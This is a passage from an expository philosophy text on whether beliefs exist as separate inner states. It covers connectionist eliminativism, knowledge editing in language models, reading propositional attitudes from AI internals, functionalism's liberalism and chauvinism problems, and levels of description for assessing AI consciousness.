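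A longer description avoids these suggestions. R responds to small dark things moving in a certain place and makes the tongue strike there, and this response evolved because such things were usually flies. "R represents a fly there" is harmless as an abbreviation of that sentence. It misleads when someone draws a conclusion the longer sentence does not support, such as that the frog expects the fly to taste good. Shea similarly limits his theory by setting beliefs and desires aside. He opens his book with a remark by the philosopher Martin Davies that correlation and function might explain what subdoxastic states are about, but probably not what beliefs are about.

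## What opaque parts mean for belief and for functionalism

A frog's brain can contain a state that means roughly "fly there" without containing a belief about flies. If every part of a person's brain were like this, it would be unclear where her beliefs were, or whether she had any. Eliminativists about belief hold that nobody has beliefs. Opaque parts also cause trouble for functionalists, who say that a state is a belief because of its role and so have to say which role that is.

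### The argument for eliminating beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that if certain connectionist models are right about human memory, people have no beliefs. They do not claim that the models are right. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyday psychology treats beliefs as discrete, meaningful states, each of which can cause actions and further beliefs.
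2. In certain networks, all the stored propositions share the same weights, so no state of the network is a separate record of one proposition.
3. If human memory works like these networks, nothing in a person's head is similar enough to a belief to be one.
4. So if human memory works like these networks, there are no beliefs.

They call the first premise propositional modularity. People find it natural to say that someone has lost a single belief. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. People also assume that one of a person's beliefs can contribute to a conclusion while another does not. Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. When the butler says he spent the evening at the hotel and came back on that train, Clouseau concludes that he is lying. According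 to everyday psychology, there is normally a fact about whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

To illustrate the second premise, Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to classify 16 propositions as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have fleas" (false). They encoded each proposition as a string of ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for what it has. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for the ten true propositions and below 0.1 for the six false ones. The network also generalised a little: it classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither was in the training set.

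A network of this shape has 68 connections. Each judgement involves many of them, and each connection affects many judgements. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a part in a judgement. They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no identifiable group of differences corresponded to the extra proposition. However, two networks trained on the same 16 propositions from different random starting weights would usually differ in many places too, which weakens this comparison as evidence.

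The third premise requires judgement. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but later astronomers still accepted that they existed. Chemists, however, concluded that phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly release, did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for deciding when to reject the things an old theory describes, but they think it depends on how deeply those things differ from the ones in the new theory.

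Ramsey and colleagues argue against identifying the network's beliefs with its activation patterns. "Dogs have fur" produces its own pattern across the four hidden units, but that pattern lasts only while the network is processing the proposition, whereas someone can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. A disposition to produce the pattern would last long enough, but they object that the network's dispositions are inseparable from one another, so there is no obvious sense in which one could be active while another was not.

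### Belief as a description of the whole person

Clark holds that to say someone has a belief is to describe what she is likely to do and say, and he denies that everyday psychology is about separate inner states. If she believes that a film starts at 11 p.m. when it starts at 10, the belief explains why she is late, even if the information behind it is scattered through her brain and partly inconsistent. Clark compares everyday psychology to a good thermometer, which can show that a child is ill without showing what the illness is.

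Paul Churchland objected that a defence like this could save any theory. Defenders of alchemy, or of the astronomy of nested crystal spheres, could say that their theory was only ever meant to describe a few large-scale regularities. Clark answers that everyday psychology does make some assumptions about the inside of the head. For example, people assume that what someone does now can depend on a stored trace of an earlier experience. That assumption would be false if a person's behaviour came from a giant table listing a response to every possible sequence of inputs, and perhaps that person would have no beliefs. Finding no sentence-like code in the person's brain would not make it false.

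Dewhurst reaches a similar conclusion from the view that the purpose of everyday psychology is to interpret, predict and explain the behaviour of whole people. Fodor expected science to find the categories of everyday psychology roughly correct, and the Churchlands expected neuroscience to replace them, but both sides assumed that everyday psychology was meant to describe in detail how thinking works. If Dewhurst is right, the discovery that one brain area is active in reading, touch and the recognition of animals is no reason to stop saying that people read.

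This view must answer a further argument from Ramsey and colleagues. Indefinitely many networks could store the information that dogs have fur, and a description of their units and weights would reveal nothing they all have in common, so a connectionist has no reason to treat them as one kind of thing. Clark replies in *Beyond Eliminativism* that a good explanation can group physically different mechanisms, as long as the grouping is interesting and useful.

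Dennett's article *Real Patterns* (1991) suggests how to tell a useful grouping from an arbitrary one. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item. Listing every square in a picture made of 10,000 black and white squares takes 10,000 bits. If the squares form regular stripes apart from 100 that are the wrong colour, a description can state the rule for the stripes and list the positions of the exceptions. Each position takes about 14 bits, so the list takes about 1,400 bits, and the rule adds only a few more. The stripes are therefore a real pattern, even though 1% of the squares don't fit. If a random half of the squares were the wrong colour, the rule would save nothing.

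Beliefs are real in this sense if ascribing them lets us predict what people do from far less information than a description of their neurons would require. The woman's belief about the full cup meets this test. No part of her brain has to match the belief, just as no single square is a stripe.

### Whether beliefs cause actions one at a time

Stripes do not cause the colours of squares, though, and people normally take beliefs to cause actions. In an exchange with Stich in 1991, Clark accepted that it must be possible to say which beliefs caused an action, but he proposed a test that does not require separate inner states. On this test, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Suppose a man sees a car crash and dials 999. His belief that there had been a crash was a cause of the call, because he would not have called without it. His belief that cats have fur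 was not a cause, because he would have called anyway.

In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich objects that the test fails when someone has another belief that could have led to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau relies on his belief about the train and not on his belief about the hotel. Without the belief about the train, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. The test would then imply that the belief about the train was not a cause, although it was the one he used. Stich points out that people often have several such beliefs.

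One could repair the test by asking what Clouseau would have concluded without the belief about the train if the belief about the hotel had played no part in his reasoning. This works only if one belief can play a part without the other, which Ramsey and colleagues say their network does not allow. A defender of the whole-person view could look for other evidence, such as whether Clouseau had just been reading a timetable or mentions the train when a colleague asks how he knows. Such evidence often settles the matter in practice, but it is not always reliable, because people can be unaware of what influenced them, like the men in Hess's experiment who did not notice the larger pupils. On the whole-person view, there may sometimes be no fact about which of two beliefs led to a conclusion.

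Clark later moved in this direction. According to Stich, Clark rejected the idea that everyday psychology must treat beliefs as "straightforwardly causally potent". Instead, he required that anyone who grasps a concept be able to judge that they have misapplied it and sometimes have conscious experiences that involve it. Stich is fairly sure that his cat cannot judge that it has misapplied a concept, yet he says that many members of his family would insist that it has beliefs. He adds that philosophers cannot discover what ordinary people assume about belief by reflection alone, and admits that he is as guilty of trying as Clark is. The first premise of the eliminativist argument therefore needs evidence as well.

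Stich also came to doubt that a false theory of belief would show that there are no beliefs. Whether it would depends on how the word "belief" gets its reference. If the word refers only to states that fit nearly everything everyday psychology says about beliefs, modest mistakes in everyday psychology would show that beliefs don't exist. William Lycan thought the word refers vaguely to some natural kind of inner state, whatever that turns out to be like. In that case, it is hard to see what could show that there are no beliefs. Stich concluded that no theory of reference is correct for such cases, so "there are no beliefs" is probably neither true nor false.

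### Separate facts in shared weights

The second premise is easier to test by experiment. Ramsey and colleagues concede that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone found that their network stored propositions separately in some hidden way. They discuss the example of a word processor, which may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, although someone who understood the system could still erase that sentence without changing the others.

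Even when two answers depend on the same weights, it can be possible to change one without changing the other. Suppose an output unit adds two inputs through weights of 3 and 1. One question is encoded as the inputs (1, 1), so its answer is 3 + 1 = 4. Another is encoded as (1, −1), so its answer is 3 − 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 from each weight leaves 1 and −1, which changes the first answer to 0 but keeps the second at 2.

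It even makes sense to say which record is having an effect. The original weights (3, 1) are the sum of (2, 2) and (1, −1).

| Question | Contribution of (2, 2) | Contribution of (1, −1) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The first two questions each use only one record, although both records are stored in the same two weights. This works because the two questions are at right angles to each other. The third question uses both records, and the edit would change its answer from 3 to 1. With two weights, only two questions can be at right angles, so a network that stores many facts in few weights cannot keep them all separate in this way. Ramsey and colleagues' network also has nonlinear hidden units, which would make the contributions harder to separate.

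Researchers have tried similar edits on language models. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues disrupted a model's activity while it processed a factual prompt, then restored the activity in one place after another to see where this recovered the right answer. Restoring activity in certain middle layers had a strong effect when the model was processing the last part of the subject's name. They then changed the weights in one such layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, with little effect on its answers about other subjects.

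Later results made these edits look less like replacing a single belief. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layers where restoring activity helped most poorly predicted where editing worked best, so a successful edit does not show where the model had stored the fact. The same year, Roi Cohen and colleagues found that edited models often failed to draw the consequences of a new fact, whereas a person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also expect to find it in Italy.

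By 2025 researchers had better editing methods, but the results were still mixed. Junfeng Fang and colleagues restricted each change to directions that should leave a set of other facts unchanged, much as in the example with two weights. Wanli Yang and colleagues found that methods with nearly perfect published scores did far worse in tests closer to ordinary use. Earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer piece by piece as it answered, so an early mistake could not lead to later ones.

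The 2026 experiments by Gurnee and colleagues concern information that a model is using rather than facts it has stored. Their spider direction can be active for one question and inactive for another, so it has some of the separateness that Ramsey and colleagues found missing. But it represents a concept, not a proposition, and its activity does not last as a standing belief does. The experiment with the Spanish passage also counts against separate beliefs, because no single component had all the effects expected of a belief that the passage was in Spanish.

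Language models therefore seem to store facts more separately than Ramsey and colleagues' argument suggests, though less separately than a word processor stores sentences. This does not show whether human memory does the same.

### Reading attitudes from a model's internals

In 2025 Chalmers proposed that researchers try to describe the internal states of AI systems as propositional attitudes, a project he calls propositional interpretability. *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?* explains that these attitudes include beliefs, desires and subjective probabilities. Their objects are propositions, for example that three is greater than two or that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco. One of Chalmers's goals is "thought logging", or keeping a running record of a system's relevant attitudes.

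A thought log would need much more than labels for features. A latent that is active on texts about the Golden Gate Bridge does not distinguish the thought that the bridge is in San Francisco from the thought that it is in Oakland. It also does not distinguish believing either thought from doubting it or imagining it for a story. With 1,000 subjects, 1,000 properties and three attitudes, there are three million possible entries. Researchers could hardly look for a separate latent for each, so they would have to find out how the model combines subjects, properties and attitudes.

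The significance of a successful log would depend on how researchers produced it. If they could change the state behind one entry and see the effects that a change of belief should have, the model would be fairly transparent at the level of those states. But a program might instead infer the entries from the model's activity as a whole. Its log could then predict the model's behavior without identifying separate causes, much as Clark and Dewhurst think everyday psychology does for people. Ramsey and colleagues would not accept such a log as evidence of beliefs.

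### Admitting too much or too little

A functionalist can reject eliminativism and still have trouble saying what makes a state a belief. If the roles that matter are relations such as unit 40's effect on unit 212, they do not appear in the everyday platitudes that Lewis wanted to use.

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block argued that functionalist definitions of mental states tend to admit too much, which he called liberalism, or exclude too much, which he called chauvinism. To illustrate liberalism, he imagined the people of China, connected by radio, each carrying out one small part of a mind's workings and together controlling an artificial body. This system could satisfy a functionalist definition of pain, but it is hard to believe that it would feel any pain beyond that of its members. A definition that required the detailed workings of human psychology might avoid this result,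 but it might also deny pain to a creature that felt pain and worked differently inside.

The two artificial animals that respond to food and threat show the same problem on a small scale. Both behave according to *f* − 2*t*, but one has separate units for food and threat, while the other has units *p* and *q* that mix them. A third animal could look up its response in a table of 10,201 entries, one for each combination of 101 food levels and 101 threat levels.

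| Proposed definition of "wants food and fears threats" | Separate units | Mixed units | Look-up table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs food against threat when it approaches or retreats | Included | Included | Included |
| Has one unit that follows food and another that follows threat | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| Has units that follow *p* and *q* | Excluded | Included | Excluded |

The first definition includes an animal that only looks up its responses, though many people would say such an animal does not want anything. Each of the other two definitions excludes an animal that behaves exactly like one it includes.

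Clark's microfunctionalism holds that mental states depend on fine-grained inner roles, which makes it much harder for strange systems to count as having mental states. The people of China, if organized to imitate a mind, would have to reproduce the relations between its simple processing units, including how those units would respond to inputs they never receive. But if a belief required one exact set of fine-grained roles, hardly any two people could share it.

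Clark's idea that everyday categories group different mechanisms helps with this. Many sets of fine-grained roles could support the skills people expect of someone who believes it will rain, and Clark's requirement of stored traces would exclude a giant look-up table. Accepting this answer means giving up Lewis's hope that platitudes could specify the inner role of a belief. The answer also sets no limit on how different two mechanisms can be and still belong to the same category, so Block could still ask where to draw the line.

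### Richer roles in the brain

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that functionalists have underestimated how much the roles found in brains restrict what can play them. Functionalists usually accept multiple realisability, the claim that systems made of very different things can be in the same kind of mental state. In 1967 Hilary Putnam called it "overwhelmingly probable" that this is true of some psychological properties. Cao treats it as an empirical hypothesis whose probability depends on how complex the roles are. Almost any heavy object can hold a door open, for example, but very few could also melt in a fire so that the door swings shut.

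Neurons do more than fire. Some release nitric oxide, a gas that can spread to cells with which they share no synapse. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them, as does adenosine, which forms when ATP breaks down. The chemistry that fuels one neuron can therefore affect how its neighbours respond. Cao traces this mixture of jobs to the brain's evolutionary history, and argues that many materials that could do any one of these jobs could not do them all.

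Speed is also part of a state's role. A state that should make someone jump out of the way of a car is useless if it takes an hour to do so. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. Even if a computer could simulate all of a brain's chemistry in principle, it might never be able to do so within the time and space available.

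Cao gives functionalists an unusual answer to Block. She says that systems such as his look-up machine do not count against functionalism, because they could never have the functional organisation of a mind. She accepts that the result is a "chauvinistic" kind of functionalism, but she applies it mainly to an organism's mental states as a whole. She is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing very specific abilities under restricted conditions, where artificial networks have already had striking successes.

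The argument applies to belief only to the extent that this chemistry is part of a belief's role. Two people with different levels of adenosine can both believe that the coffee is ready, and so can one person before and after a nap. Cao discusses a related point by Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares the stable functions of living things to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while everything in it moves. Cao agrees that descriptions at this middle level would be valuable, but she is less confident that any could apply across very different kinds of systems.

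### Replacing neurons one at a time

A well-known thought experiment supports the opposite conclusion. Zenon Pylyshyn described a version in 1980 in which chips gradually replace a person's brain cells, each with the same input-output function as the cell it replaces. Chalmers used a similar case in 1995 to argue that consciousness depends on functional organisation and not on material:

1. If a chip responds exactly as a neuron would, the rest of the brain works as before, and the woman behaves as before.
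2. If surgeons repeat this for every neuron, she ends up with a brain made of chips and still behaves as before.
3. If she lost her conscious experience along the way, she would lose it either suddenly or gradually.
4. A sudden loss would mean that a tiny change, such as one more chip, made all the difference. During a gradual loss, she would sincerely describe bright colours while experiencing only faint ones, although her thinking was otherwise unimpaired. Both seem implausible.
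5. So she would probably remain conscious.

This reasoning seems to apply to belief too. With a brain made of chips, the woman would still reach for the full cup, carry it carefully and warn her guest about the stairs. It is hard to say which chip would have ended her belief that the cup was full.

Cao's argument challenges the first step. Suppose the chips send and receive spikes perfectly but release no nitric oxide. If chips replaced one in a thousand of the cells that release it, the remaining neurons might receive about 0.1% less, which might not matter. If chips replaced half of those cells, the loss would be about 50%. An error too small to notice with one chip could therefore become large as chips replace more cells.

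Engineers could give each chip a supply of the gas, sensors for adenosine and a way to form new connections. Cao also counts a neuron's internal changes as part of its output, because they affect how it responds later, so the chip would have to reproduce those too. Each added requirement reduces the range of materials the chip could be made from.

However, a chip might not have to match a neuron perfectly. People keep their beliefs even though their neurons vary from day to day and some die, so a chip might only have to match a neuron about as well as the neuron matches itself a day later. Nobody knows whether anything except a living cell can meet even this lower standard.

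The brain made of chips keeps the fine-grained roles of the original, so its parts are just as opaque. Even if such a replacement is possible, the thought experiment gives no reason to think that a system with very different inner roles, such as a language model, has the same mental states merely because it behaves similarly.

### The choice of level

These disputes are partly about how much detail a description needs. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, build a framework for assessing consciousness in AI systems around this question. They distinguish five levels, from the coarsest to the finest:

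| Level | What a description includes |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | Inputs and outputs only |
| Computational | How the system processes information to get from inputs to outputs |
| Intrinsic causal structure | How the system's physical parts affect one another |
| Organismic | The functions of a living organism |
| Organism-environment | The organism's interaction with its surroundings |

Two systems are the same under a coarse description if they differ only in details it leaves out. The two animals that compute *f* − 2*t* are the same at the behavioural level but differ at the computational level. A theory's critical level is the coarsest one that keeps every detail relevant to consciousness under that theory. Chandaria and colleagues warn that this is an idealisation, because a theory's requirements may belong to several levels.

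Whether a simulated brain would be conscious depends on the critical level. John Searle argued that it would not be, just as a simulated hurricane makes nothing wet. But Chandaria and colleagues point out that a simulated calculator really does add. A simulation reproduces the computational level and discards the physical details below it, so Searle's comparison assumes that those details matter to consciousness.

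Chandaria and colleagues reach an overall estimate by averaging the results for the different levels, weighted by how likely each level is to be the critical one. As a simplified example, suppose there are only two levels, and the evidence about a language model would make consciousness 60% likely if the computational level were critical but 1% likely if the organismic level were. Someone who is 90% confident in the computational level would get an overall estimate of 54%, while someone who is 90% confident in the organismic level would get 7% from the same evidence. Chandaria and colleagues' own assessments of current language models range from below 1% to roughly 80%. They stress that this range shows how much the result depends on the assumptions and is not an empirical finding about how likely the models are to be conscious.

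Belief could have a much coarser critical level than consciousness if Clark and Dewhurst are right that belief is a matter of what whole people do, with only a few requirements about what happens inside them. A system might then have beliefs without being conscious. Dewhurst's view allows this, but Clark's does not, because he requires believers to have some conscious experiences.
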